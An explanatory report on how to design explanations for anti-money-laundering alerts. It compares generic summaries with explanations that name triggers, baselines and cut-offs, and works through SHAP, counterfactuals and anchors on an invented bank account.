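# Designing AI explanations that professionals can act on: specific triggers and thresholds compared with generic summaries

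## What an explanation of an alert contains

Banks, hospitals and airlines use automated systems to monitor more payments, patients and flights than people could watch unaided. When such a system finds a case that may need attention, it passes the case, called an *alert*, to a professional, who decides what to do. Many systems attach an explanation, which is a sentence, chart or list that gives the reason for the alert. Explainable AI, the field that develops these explanations, has often done better on its own technical tests than in the workplace. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026) cites studies in which users such as doctors and teachers could do little with explanations that had passed those tests.

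Banks face this problem daily when they monitor accounts for money laundering, which is disguising criminal proceeds as legitimate income. Their analysts work through long queues of alerts and must be able to justify closing an alert as well as pursuing one.

The account in the following example is invented, and so is every figure in it. Its usual weekly inflow is €4,000. In the last seven days it received €38,000, 16 of the payers were new, and 92% of the money left within 24 hours. The bank's model gives the account a score of 0.91, and the bank sends an analyst every account that scores 0.80 or more. Here is one explanation she might receive:

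> This account shows unusual activity and elevated risk factors.

And here is another:

> The account received €38,000 in the last seven days, compared with €4,000 in a usual week. 92% of the €38,000 left within 24 hours, and 16 of the payers were new. With everything else unchanged, an inflow below €19,000 would not have raised this alert. The first records to check are the week's incoming transfers, by payer and payment reference, and the accounts that received the outgoing money.

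The analyst learns from the first explanation only that the system has raised an alert, which she already knew. She still has to look through the customer file and several months of transactions for anything unusual. She also cannot dispute the explanation, because almost nothing she finds could prove it false.

The second gives her two lists to check, the payers and the recipients. If the 16 payers all wrote "ski trip" in the reference field and the money went to a travel agency, the customer is probably the treasurer of a club and she can close the alert. If the payers have nothing in common and the money went to four private accounts opened last month, she has good reason to suspect a *money mule*, someone whose account receives stolen money and passes it on. She can also dispute the explanation if, for example, the same club travels every January, because €4,000 would then be a poor description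 of a usual January week.

The second explanation has five parts. The *trigger* is a fact about the case without which the system would not have raised the alert. Here it is the size of the inflow, and its *value* is €38,000. The *baseline* is what the value is compared with, here the customer's own past, though it could also be the behaviour of similar customers. The *cut-off*, €19,000, is the size of inflow at which this alert would stop if all other inputs stayed the same. Finding it requires running the model on altered versions of the account. The fifth part is the record to open. An explanation may also contain a *named pattern*, a combination of behaviour that the profession already has a word for. For example, analysts would call money that arrives and leaves within a day "pass-through".

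A fact can raise the score without being a trigger. If the account would still have scored 0.84 with no new payers, then the new payers raised the score but did not cause the alert, and an analyst who found all 16 of them harmless would still not have accounted for the alert.

The first explanation is a *generic summary*, which means it would read much the same for many different alerts. A simple way to recognise one is to ask whether anyone would notice if it were attached to the next alert in the queue.

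### Alert threshold, rule threshold and cut-off

The example contains two numbers that people loosely call "the threshold", and monitoring systems commonly involve a third.

| Term | What it limits | What fixes it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold | The model's score | A choice by the bank, the same for every case the model scores | 0.80 |
| Rule threshold | One quantity, such as an amount of cash | Law or bank policy | $10,000 in cash |
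| Cut-off | One input of one particular alert | The model, the alert threshold and the rest of the case | €19,000 |

A *score* is the number the model gives a case, and the *alert threshold* is the score at or above which a case becomes an alert. A score is easiest to use when it can be read as a probability, so that about 91 in 100 accounts with a score of 0.91 turn out to be true cases. A model's raw scores do not automatically match probabilities in this way. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for finding money mules at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. The developers adjusted the raw scores against known results so that roughly eight in ten accounts with a score of 0.8 would be true cases. Above that score, the predicted and observed rates in their test differed by about two percentage points on average.

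A *rule threshold* is a limit that people have set on one quantity. The standard example is the US law that requires banks to report every currency transaction over $10,000, whether or not it involves money laundering (*Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning*, 2022).

The cut-off follows from the model; nobody sets it. Another customer with the same €38,000 inflow might have a cut-off of €30,000, or none if other facts would keep the score above 0.80 whatever the inflow. The cut-off also changes when the bank changes its alert threshold. At a threshold of 0.90, the invented account would still be an alert, but only just, and its cut-off would be much closer to €38,000, provided the score rises with the inflow.

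Mixing up the terms can cause problems. An explanation containing "inflow exceeded the threshold of €19,000" would lead a reader to believe that the bank has a policy limit of that amount. The analyst might repeat this claim in the case record, and an auditor might later ask to see the policy.

### From score to outcome

At OCBC, the model scores between 20,000 and 30,000 cases a week, but analysts can investigate only about 100, so the alert threshold of 0.8 has to cut the cases to roughly that number. But Zhang and colleagues report that in tests on past cases, about one in five true mules scored below 0.8 and would not have reached an analyst immediately.

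*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes an anti-money laundering (AML) alert record that contains the rule or score that produced the alert, the thresholds, the time window and the type of alert. The analyst reads this record alongside the transactions, the customer's profile and any earlier cases, then dismisses the alert, keeps the account under watch or escalates the alert for deeper investigation.

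Even an escalated alert is some way from an accusation. The FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual for examiners of American banks under the Bank Secrecy Act, divides the work into five components: identifying unusual activity, managing the alerts, deciding whether to file a suspicious activity report, completing and filing it, and monitoring activity that continues. The bank normally has 30 days to file, and the period does not start when the software flags a transaction. It starts when a review has given the bank reason to suspect something. The manual gives the reason for this: a house sale, an inheritance or a gift can each put a sum into an account that looks nothing like the customer's normal activity. (In the invented case the 16 new payers already make an inheritance unlikely, which is the kind of inference that a generic summary does not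 allow.)

It helps to separate the system's output, the decision a person makes and the outcome that follows, as the doctors and teachers interviewed by Mansi and colleagues did. In their medical example, the system recommends 30 mg of penicillin (the output), the doctor prescribes 50 mg (the decision), and the patient's pain eases (the outcome). For the invented account, the output is an alert with a score of 0.91, the decision is the analyst's, and the outcome may be that the bank stops stolen money or that a club treasurer cannot pay for the bus. An explanation can affect the outcome only by affecting the decision.

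Outcomes in this field are also hard to observe. At OCBC, analysts confirmed 89% of the model's alerts as mules, compared with 61% for the older rule-based system, but they made those judgements with the model's output in front of them. The customers they confirm or clear become training examples for the next version of the model, so an explanation that misleads an analyst could also affect later alerts.

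### Fixed rules and learned models

Suppose the bank had no model and relied on a rule that raises an alert when an account receives more than €25,000 in seven days. The invented account would break the rule, and explaining the alert would need no extra work, because the rule's wording contains the trigger and the limit. With a single rule like this, the rule threshold and the cut-off are the same number, which is probably why people trained on rules use one word for both. This stops being true when two rules flag the same account independently, because removing either breach leaves the alert in place, so neither fact alone is a trigger.

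Rules can be more elaborate than this, but a person still chose each condition and can read it. The FFIEC manual describes reports that pick out cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000, or small deposits that add up to $30,000 over 15 days. Both are meant to find customers who stay just under the reporting limit.

A learned model instead develops its own way of combining inputs from past cases with known results. The OCBC model uses 280 inputs, covering payments, account history, connections to other customers and sudden changes of pace. Zhang and colleagues argue that no single sign identifies a mule but that a combination of several moderate oddities does, which a rule about one quantity misses. However, the model returns a score without a reason. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of international banks, says in its guidance *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious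 Activity, Part II* that rules give analysts a clear but blunt reason for an alert, while in newer systems many factors together produce the alert and investigators still need to know why it arose. The score alone cannot explain this. Staff at the bank in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) worked with a model whose score was open to interpretation and gave neither investigators nor auditors a sufficient explanation.

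With a learned model, somebody has to add the explanation, usually a *feature attribution*, which is a list that divides the score among the inputs. SHAP and LIME are the best-known methods for producing one. Such a list may give analysts more information than the old rules did. At one bank in *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021), the model's alerts came with the most relevant features, and the rule-based alerts did not. But relevance is a matter of degree, and a list of relevant features does not show which of them the alert depended on. Showing that requires a *counterfactual explanation*, such as the sentence about €19,000, which states what would have had to differ for the output to change.

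### Faithful, understandable, persuasive, actionable

People praise explanations for four different qualities, often without saying which they mean. An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately describes what the model computed. It is *understandable* if the reader can correctly restate it, and *persuasive* if it makes the reader more likely to believe the alert (researchers usually call this "plausible"). It is *actionable* if it gives the user something to check, decide or do that they could not have worked out without it.

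An explanation can easily have one of these qualities without the others. A line from the OCBC system reads "txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum: SHAP = +0.34". It is faithful, as far as the method goes, but almost no analyst could understand it. "Elevated risk factors" is easy to understand but gives an analyst nothing to act on. If a language model wrote that the invented customer "sends money to high-risk countries" when the destination had played no part in the score, the sentence would be persuasive but unfaithful. This is a practical danger, because the language models that Zhang and colleagues tested to put attributions into words sometimes overstated a contribution tenfold.

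Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished faithful explanations from persuasive ones with an imaginary system that highlights parts of a text. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users soon make better decisions with the highlights than without them, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer. Better decisions therefore do not prove that an explanation is faithful.

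*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, though a faithful one may be too technical to act on. This seems right for alerts. If the explanation cites the 16 new payers but the score was actually based on how quickly the money left, an analyst who finds the payers innocent could close the alert without looking at what raised it. Faithfulness is difficult to check because nobody can observe a complex model's reasoning directly. Researchers rely on indirect tests with differing assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls the matter an open problem. A faithful explanation also describes only the model's computation, so every word of the second explanation could be accurate and the customer could still be an innocent club treasurer.

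"Actionable" has a second meaning in the literature, which can be confusing. In work on *recourse*, the means by which people can reverse decisions about themselves, an explanation is actionable if the person affected can change the fact it cites. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) gives the example of a rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have brought an interview. The applicant can act on this explanation by finding an internship. The analyst cannot lower a customer's inflow and should not try, but she can find out where the money came from.

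Mansi and colleagues count a change of mind as an action, based on interviews in which one doctor expected to trust a system more after seeing its variables, but conceded that trusting was "not an active verb". For alerts, it is safer not to count a change of mind alone, because a persuasive explanation of a wrong alert also raises trust, and trust alone gives the analyst nothing to check. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this stricter reading by defining an action as a decision that people would not otherwise have taken.

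None of these definitions implies that specific explanations lead to better decisions. Orgad and colleagues distinguish how precisely a piece of work specifies an action from how well anyone has tested that the action does good. The second explanation of the invented alert is precise but untested. Experiments with fraud analysts can provide evidence on whether it would help, but examples from practice cannot settle the question. Zhang and colleagues print two explanations that their system wrote for real alerts, both about customers whom the analysts confirmed as mules. One rests largely on activity "significantly higher than typical", with no figure for either the activity or the typical level. The other gives figures of 97 counterparties in 180 days and payments to nine countries, but it also omits the baseline and the cut-off.

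## Deciding which choice the explanation should help with

Whether the missing baselines in those OCBC explanations mattered depends on what the analysts could have done with them. The designer of an explanation therefore considers the user's choices before the model. The designer lists the choices, works out what would happen if each one were wrong, and identifies which facts would lead the user to change from one choice to another.

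For the invented account, the analyst can close the alert, investigate it herself, escalate it to a specialist, or ask for the account to be blocked. Closing is quick, but if the customer is a mule, more stolen money will pass through. Investigating takes time that she could spend on other alerts, and escalating takes a specialist's time. Only a block can stop money leaving, but it does the most harm to an innocent customer. With 92% of the €38,000 already gone, at most €3,040 of the week's money remains, so a block would mainly catch future transfers.

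Not everyone who sees an alert has all four choices. In *EUCA*, a framework for designing explanations for people without technical training, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) point out that two people can want different things from the same prediction. A house seller may want to know how to raise the predicted price, while her estate agent wants to know why it differs from his own estimate. If a bank lets analysts only close or escalate an alert, facts relevant to a block belong in the specialist's version of the explanation.

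### When a fact can change the decision

Some invented costs show how this works. Suppose that closing the alert on a real mule does €10,000 of damage on average, and that escalating an innocent customer costs €500 in staff time and inconvenience. If *p* is the probability that the customer is a mule, closing has an expected cost of 10,000*p* and escalating has an expected cost of 500(1 − *p*). Closing is the cheaper choice only when

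10,000*p* < 500(1 − *p*), which means *p* < 500/10,500, or about 0.048.

The analyst starts with a probability of 91%, so she should escalate unless she finds something that lowers it below about 5%. A change to 97% or 60% wouldn't affect her choice. Evidence that the customer is a club treasurer might well lower it below 5%, which is why the explanation lists the payers and recipients as the first things to check.

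The same costs limit how much an explanation can be worth. Of 100 alerts with a score of 0.91, about nine concern innocent customers. Escalating all 100 would waste about €4,500, or €45 per alert, so even knowing exactly who was innocent could save no more than €45 per alert. If investigating takes an hour and costs €60, the analyst should escalate without looking, but if the explanation directs her to the right two lists and she can settle the matter in ten minutes for €10, she should investigate.

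*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) gives a general form of this calculation. It compares a perfectly rational user's expected score on the decision when she has all the features of the case (R_X) with her expected score when she knows only how common true cases are (R_∅). The difference, R_X − R_∅, is the most that an explanation could add by helping someone use the features fully. When it is small, even the best explanation can add little. A rational user who had already taken in every feature would gain nothing from having them explained. Explanations have practical value because real analysts have limited time and attention.

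The result depends heavily on the costs. If escalation led straight to a block and a mistake cost €5,000, closing the alert would be better at any probability below one third, and perfect knowledge would be worth up to €450 per alert. The calculation also doesn't apply to the decision to report, because once a review has given an American bank reason to suspect a crime, the bank cannot weigh its duty to file against staff time.

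For the invented account, the facts and choices fit together like this:

| Fact | Choice affected | Record to check |
|---|---|---|
| €38,000 arrived in a week, compared with a usual €4,000 | Close if a season or known event explains it; otherwise investigate | The same weeks in earlier years; the customer file |
| 16 of the payers were new | Close if they share an innocent purpose; escalate if nothing connects them | Incoming transfers, by payer and payment reference |
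| 92% of the money left within 24 hours | Close if it paid a supplier that fits the purpose; escalate if it went to newly opened private accounts | Outgoing transfers, by recipient |
| At most €3,040 of the money remains | Block now, or finish investigating first | Current balance and pending payments |
| An inflow below €19,000 would not have raised the alert | Move towards closing if more than €19,000 has an innocent source; otherwise keep investigating | The largest incoming transfers |

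The last row shows how the analyst can use the cut-off. If the analyst can account for more than half of the inflow, the rest would probably not have raised an alert. This is only a guide, because removing those payments would also change the number of new payers and the share of money that left quickly.

The table also shows that the longer explanation in the previous section left out how much money was still in the account. That figure matters when deciding whether to block the account, which is the choice that could do an innocent customer the most harm. The analyst may be able to settle the case from the payment references even if the model never used them, so the explanation should list the facts that raised the alert separately from the records that could settle the case. Otherwise the analyst might write in the case file that the model had found something suspicious in the references.

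### Writing down what the user should do

The table lists guesses about how an analyst will behave. Mansi and colleagues offer a way to make such guesses testable, based on their interviews with nine doctors and five teachers. The doctors imagined using an AI system to choose drug doses for a hospital patient whom other doctors were also treating. The teachers imagined using one to place students in computer science courses. Each looked at a non-interactive mock screen and said what they would do with it.

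The researchers used 737 quotations to build a catalogue that links 12 categories of information to 60 actions. Thirteen of the actions take place within the system, such as correcting data, and 17 take place outside it, such as consulting a colleague. The other 30 are mental, such as comparing the output with what one already knows.

One category, "alternative outcomes with the model", covers statements like the one about €19,000. Participants wanted this information so they could see other possible outcomes, change a decision or ask for help with the system. But they most often mentioned "cross references", which are outside sources they already trusted, such as practice guidelines for the doctors and state standards for the teachers. The record to check in an alert serves a similar purpose, since it lets the analyst test the system's output against something other than the system.

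To use the catalogue, a designer picks a piece of information, names the action it should lead to, and finds out whether users take that action. Mansi and colleagues illustrate this with software that helps child welfare workers decide which reports to investigate. The designer might expect a risk score to change which reports the workers choose. If the workers instead say they mainly need to consult colleagues and share their reasons, the designer could add information about how colleagues decided similar cases.

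For the invented account, an expectation might read:

> If the explanation gives the analyst the number of new payers and a link to their transfers, she will read the payment references before she closes or escalates the alert.

The bank's logs could show this expectation to be wrong, for example if analysts keep opening the customer file and never follow the link. The logs couldn't test a vaguer expectation such as "the analyst will understand the alert better." A second expectation should cover the decision itself, because an analyst can read every reference and still decide badly. For example, the bank might expect analysts with the link to close more alerts on innocent accounts without closing more alerts on mule accounts.

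Fourteen interviews about imaginary cases cannot confirm either kind of expectation. The participants described what they would do, which may differ from what they do when they are busy at work, and the scenarios had no right answers to judge their decisions against. Mansi and colleagues counted 2,190 mental actions, compared with 200 within the system and 270 outside it, but these are counts of coded remarks, and it is easier to mention a thought than to make a phone call. The screen may also have influenced the answers. Its search bar led to research papers and teaching standards, which probably helped make cross references so popular.

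The scenarios also differ from monitoring because the doctor already has a patient to treat and the teacher has a student to place, while the analyst has to decide whether there is a case. A bank could use the method, but it would need to interview its own analysts to fill in the catalogue.

### Describing the situation or recommending the action

A designer who knows the choices could simply recommend one. Researchers who study how people work with automation have long compared *status displays*, which describe the situation, with *command displays*, which recommend an action. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* ranks alarms by how much of a person's work they take over. A master alarm, which signals only that something is wrong, ranks below an alarm that identifies the specific situation, and an alarm that also advises a response ranks higher still. An explanation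 that says only "elevated risk factors" is like a master alarm, because it doesn't identify the specific situation.

In 1990, Crocoll and Coury compared displays of status information with displays of recommendations, using a simulated air-defence task in which people had to identify aircraft and decide whether to engage them. Both helped about equally when they were correct, but wrong recommendations harmed performance more than wrong status information did.

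Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested the same question with 27 pilots who had to respond to ice on the aircraft. Ice can form on the wing or the tailplane and cause either to stall. To recover from a wing stall the pilot lowers the nose, while a tailplane stall requires pulling back on the controls. Nine pilots had a status display that showed where the ice was, nine had a command display that showed how to respond, and nine had neither.

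*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports that the pilots in the experiment flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. The displays were right 70% of the time. The stall rate was 30% for pilots with no display, 18% when a display was right and 89% when it was wrong.

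If those rates held for every approach, a display that was right 70% of the time would lead to a stall rate of about 39%, worse than with no display. It would have to be right about 83% of the time to match the pilots who flew without one. This is a rough calculation from a small experiment. The published stall rates combine the two displays, but Sarter and Schroeder report that wrong information was especially harmful with the command display and when the type of icing was unfamiliar. They conclude that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the system is perfectly reliable.

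But wrong information from the status display also left pilots worse off than no display. A pilot who believes the ice is on the tailplane will choose the response for tailplane ice, whether or not the display recommends it. An explanation that names the wrong trigger can likewise lead a professional to choose the wrong response.

The analyst can check an explanation more easily than the pilot can. She can open the list of transfers and see whether the payers are new, while pilots cannot always see the tailplane and have almost no time to check anything during a stall. This protects her only if the status explanation contains facts specific enough to check.

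Bragg and colleagues suggest that a command display may be better when a pilot must respond at once, even at the risk of some wrong actions, and that a status display may be better when there is more time or a wrong action would be very serious. For a bank, this could justify recommending a short hold on a payment that is about to leave, because the bank can release the payment an hour later. It would not justify recommending that the analyst close the alert or block the account for weeks. Recommending that she check the incoming transfers first carries less risk, because she loses only a few minutes if the recommendation is wrong.

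Jamieson and Skraaning have reservations about using data from such experiments to predict how people will perform with any reasonably complex system, because its behaviour emerges from many interacting parts. A bank should therefore treat the icing result as a reason to test its own explanations on wrong alerts, without assuming that its analysts will make mistakes as often as the pilots did.

### Requiring a response to every alert

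Industrial plants have a stricter rule about what may interrupt an operator. The International Society of Automation (ISA) sets it out in its standard ISA-18.2, *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016). According to *Alarm Management*, a guide from the consultancy exida, this standard and its international counterpart, IEC 62682, define an alarm as a signal to the operator indicating a problem that requires a timely response. In an interview in Control Global's *A step-by-step approach to managing alarms*, an engineer named Sands states the response requirement more exactly: "There must be a defined operator response to correct the condition." He remembers a DuPont plant where a pump set off one alarm when it switched on and another when it switched off.

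Engineers apply the rule before an alarm goes into use. For each alarm that qualifies, ISA has them document the setpoint (the value at which it sounds), the cause, the consequence and the action the operator should take. *Alarm Management* (2022), a technical bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health, classifies an alarm that requires no action as a nuisance.

The rule is less useful for bank alerts than it seems, because every alert passes it. Somebody has to decide what to do with each alert, so "investigate" can always be listed as the response. Bank staff must first find out whether there is anything to correct, whereas plant operators correct a condition that instruments have already measured.

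A stricter version would require each type of alert to specify which record the analyst should open first and which findings would lead them to close or escalate the alert. "Group the new payers by payment reference; close if they share a purpose that the outgoing payments confirm" would meet this requirement, but "Review the account" would not, because it would suit every alert in the queue.

A bank should be more careful than a plant about removing warnings that require no immediate action, because an unusual pattern may still matter when a second one appears next month. Rockwell Automation, which makes industrial control equipment, has a separate category for abnormal conditions that an operator should know about but need not act on. It calls these "alerts", although in this report an alert always requires a decision. A bank could record such patterns in the customer's file without adding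 them to the queue.

Plant engineers can write their response to each alarm in advance because the alarm has a known setpoint and a short list of likely causes. A bank can do the same for a fixed rule, and perhaps for a named pattern such as pass-through, but not for every combination of the 280 inputs in a model like OCBC's. When an alert fits no named pattern, the right first step depends on which facts triggered it.

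## Working out what triggered the alert

A model with three inputs is enough to show how to find those facts, and how the best-known methods can miss them. Let *r* be the week's inflow divided by the usual weekly inflow, *p* the number of new payers, and *s* the share of the money that left within 24 hours. The model combines them as

z = −4 + 0.3r + 0.1p + 2s

and turns z into a score with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which always gives a number between 0 and 1. Statisticians call z the *log-odds*. A higher z always means a higher score, so it is safe to do the arithmetic with z, where it is simpler, and convert at the end.

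The invented account has r = 9.5, p = 16 and s = 0.92. So z = −4 + 2.85 + 1.60 + 1.84 = 2.29, and the score is 0.91, as before. The cut-offs will differ from the earlier €19,000 because this model is much simpler than a real bank's.

### What a feature attribution measures

A feature attribution compares the account with an average one. Suppose the average customer has r = 1, p = 1 and s = 0.2, which gives z = −3.2 and a score of 0.04. The invented account is 5.49 higher, and the attribution divides those 5.49 points among the inputs:

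- inflow: 0.3 × (9.5 − 1) = 2.55
- new payers: 0.1 × (16 − 1) = 1.50
- share forwarded: 2 × (0.92 − 0.2) = 1.44

The division is this easy only because each input adds to z separately. If two inputs strengthen each other, the credit each one gets depends on which comes first. The *Shapley value*, which game theorists devised for sharing the winnings of a team among its players, deals with this by averaging over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on it. The Shapley value of input *i* among *n* inputs is

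φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out *i*. The term v(S) is the output one would expect from the model knowing only the inputs in S, so the second bracket is the change in that expectation on learning *i* as well. The first bracket is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before *i*. With three inputs, it is 1/3 when *i* comes first, 1/3 when it comes last, and 1/6 for each of the two ways it can come second.

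The averaging matters if the bank wants attributions for the score itself. The new payers add 0.11 to the expected score if they are considered first (from 0.04 to 0.15) and 0.22 if they are considered last (from 0.69 to 0.91). With the average customer as the reference, the formula gives 0.44 for the inflow, 0.22 for the new payers and 0.21 for the share forwarded, which add up to the difference between 0.04 and 0.91.

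LIME instead makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. Lundberg and Lee showed that this kind of fit yields Shapley values under one particular weighting of the copies, but not under LIME's own.

Neither method uses the alert threshold. The list would be 2.55, 1.50 and 1.44 whether the bank set the threshold at 0.50 or 0.90. But whether a fact is a trigger depends on the threshold, so the list cannot show which facts are triggers.

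### Calculating the cut-offs

A score of 0.80 corresponds to z = ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.386, and the account exceeds that by 0.904. Dividing 0.904 by an input's weight gives the change in that input that would stop the alert. For the inflow this is 0.904/0.3, or about 3, so r would have to fall from 9.5 to about 6.5, which is an inflow of €26,000. At a threshold of 0.50, z has to fall below zero, and the results look quite different:

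| Input | Attribution | Cut-off at threshold 0.80 | Cut-off at threshold 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflow, €38,000 | 2.55 | About €26,000 | About €7,500 |
| New payers, 16 | 1.50 | 6 or fewer | None; with no new payers the score is still 0.67 |
| Share forwarded, 92% | 1.44 | About 47% | None; with nothing forwarded the score is still 0.61 |

All three facts are triggers at the higher threshold. Only the inflow is a trigger at the lower threshold, although the new payers still account for more than a quarter of the total attribution.

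A computer can find a cut-off by trial, even in a model with 280 inputs that nobody could solve by hand. It sets the inflow halfway between €4,000 and €38,000, runs the model, and keeps whichever half contains the point where the alert stops. Nine runs narrow the range to less than €100. This works if the score only rises as the inflow rises. If the score can also fall, the bank has to test values across the whole range, because the alert might stop at one amount and start again at another.

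Rounding the cut-off can also make an explanation false. The exact cut-off here is about €25,950, so "an inflow below €26,000 would not have raised this alert" is false for an inflow of €25,980. Rounding down to €25,000 makes the sentence less precise but always true.

### When only a combination clears the alert

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, define a counterfactual explanation in a way that also covers facts that matter only together. It is a set of inputs with two properties: changing all of them changes the decision, and changing only some of them does not. A trigger is then a set with one member. Applying the definition to the invented account requires a replacement value for each input, and the averages will do for now:

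| Alert threshold | Smallest sets of inputs that clear the alert when set to average |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | Inflow; new payers; share forwarded |
| 0.50 | Inflow; new payers and share forwarded together |
| 0.40 | Any two of the three |

At 0.40 no fact is a trigger on its own. (Strictly, an inflow of about €2,000 would clear the alert, but that is half the customer's usual week and would tell the analyst nothing.) The explanation should then say so directly:

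> A combination of facts triggered this alert. It would not have fired if any two of these had been at normal levels: the inflow, the number of new payers, and the share of money forwarded.

If the analyst learns that the 16 payers are members of a ski club, she has dealt with one of the three and still has another to account for. If the explanation had listed three "main factors" instead, she might have closed the alert after the first.

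Lowering the threshold has the same effect as raising the score, so the table also shows that weaker alerts tend to have more single triggers, because almost any change would bring them under the threshold. A very strong alert may have no single triggers at all. Analysts could easily mistake a long list of triggers for a sign of strong evidence.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues found the same pattern in real loan data. They trained a model on loans from Lending Club, an American lending platform, and simulated a lender that refused applicants with a predicted default risk above 23%. For one refused applicant, they allowed only the loan amount and the income to change, and applied SHAP to the decision rather than the score. Changing either feature was enough for approval, and SHAP gave each a weight of 0.5. When they lowered the limit by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant needed to change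 both, but the weights were still 0.5 each. Applying SHAP to the decision takes the threshold into account, but the weights still don't show whether the applicant needs to change one feature or both.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, distinguish *contrastive* explanations, the smallest sets of inputs whose change can alter the output, from *abductive* ones, the smallest sets that guarantee the output if their values stay the same. If each input of the invented account can take only its actual or its average value, the abductive sets at a threshold of 0.50 are "inflow and new payers" and "inflow and share forwarded". An abductive set always shares at least one input with every contrastive set, so a program that has found all the sets of one kind can work out the other. The contrastive sets are more useful to an analyst looking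 for a reason to close the alert, while a supervisor who asks what was enough to raise it needs the abductive ones.

When clearing the alert takes changes to several inputs, the analyst may also want to know which input to check first. *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* (Meulemeester, De Oliveira and Martens, 2023) applies the Shapley idea to a single counterfactual, dividing the drop in the score among its changes. This is a better use of attribution because every input on the list is part of a set that clears the alert when changed.

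### Searching for counterfactuals in a large model

With 280 inputs there are 39,060 pairs and more than 3.6 million sets of three, so testing every combination for every alert is impractical. Fernández-Loría and colleagues use a search that tries the most promising sets first. At a threshold of 0.50, it would treat the invented account as follows:

1. Set each input to its average in turn and record the score: 0.44 for the inflow, 0.69 for the new payers and 0.70 for the share forwarded.
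2. Take the lowest. At 0.44 the alert stops, so "inflow" is an explanation, and the search ignores any larger set that contains it.
3. Take the next lowest. At 0.69 the alert continues, so add another input. New payers and share forwarded together give 0.34, and the alert stops.
4. Check that neither member of the pair would have been enough alone, then record the pair as a second explanation.

The search stops after a fixed number of rounds, 30 by default, so it can miss explanations in a large model. The designer can also set a penalty for changing each input, and the search tries changes with low penalties first. Fernández-Loría and colleagues give the example of a man who receives an automated warning about his risk of a heart attack. The explanation "There would have been no warning if you were a woman" may be true, but he cannot act on it, so the designer gives sex an infinite penalty.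 A bank could give a low penalty to inputs that its analysts can check in the transaction list. The analyst would then see whichever of several true explanations is easiest to check, and the bank should store the others in case an auditor asks for them.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, treat the search as an optimisation. They look for the altered case x′ that solves

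min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real case, x′ is the altered case, f is the model, and y′ is the score to reach, which for an alert would be just under 0.80. The first term penalises missing that score, and the second penalises distance from the real case. The program starts with a small λ, finds the best x′, and raises λ until the model's score for x′ is close enough to y′. It repeats this from several random starting points because a single run can settle on a poor answer.

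The result depends heavily on how the program measures distance. A change of 1 is small for the number of new payers but impossible for a share that starts at 0.92. Wachter and colleagues therefore divide each change by the input's *median absolute deviation*, the median distance between customers' values and their median, and add up the results. This measure tends to produce answers that change only a few inputs, which makes them easier to read.

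Suppose the deviations are 0.5 for the inflow ratio, 1 for new payers and 0.15 for the share forwarded. Clearing the alert at 0.80 then takes a change of about 6 deviations in the inflow ratio, 10 in new payers or 3 in the share forwarded. The nearest counterfactual is therefore "if 47% of the money had left within 24 hours", which concerns the input with the smallest attribution. If the inflow ratio's deviation were 1.2, the nearest counterfactual would concern the inflow instead. Both counterfactuals are true of the model, and which one the analyst reads depends on the distance measure.

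One remedy is to show more than one counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues suggest using the different results their method finds from random starting points. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) describes *DiCE*, which offers several different counterfactuals for the same case. Two or three are probably enough for an analyst, and each should concern a different record.

### Rules that keep the alert in place

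In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) define an *anchor* as an if-then rule that is true of the case and nearly always gives the same output, whatever the other inputs are. Its *precision* is the proportion of cases meeting the rule that get that output, and they require it to be at least 95%. Its *coverage* is the proportion of all cases that meet the rule. In a model of Lending Club loans, the rule "FICO score of 649 or below" (FICO is an American credit score) was enough to predict a bad loan. For applicants with middling scores, the rule needed a second condition about the size of the loan.

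The method builds the rule one condition at a time:

1. Start with an empty rule, which every case meets.
2. List the conditions that are true of this case and that could extend the rule.
3. For each extended rule, draw cases that meet it, run the model on them, and count how often the output stays the same. Draw more cases for the rules that are hardest to tell apart.
4. Keep the rule with the highest precision. Stop if its precision is at least 95% with high confidence; otherwise add another condition.

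For the invented account at a threshold of 0.80, one such rule is "inflow at least eight times the usual, at least 13 new payers, and at least 85% forwarded". Any account that meets it has a z of at least 1.40, so the rule's precision in this model is 100%.

Readers may mistake 13 for the cut-off. The invented account with 12 new payers would not meet the rule but would still score 0.87, because its other values are well above the minimum. An account above the rule's limits will always raise an alert, but one below them may or may not. If a bank uses anchors, the sentence stating the rule should begin "Accounts like this always raise an alert when", and a separate sentence should give the cut-off.

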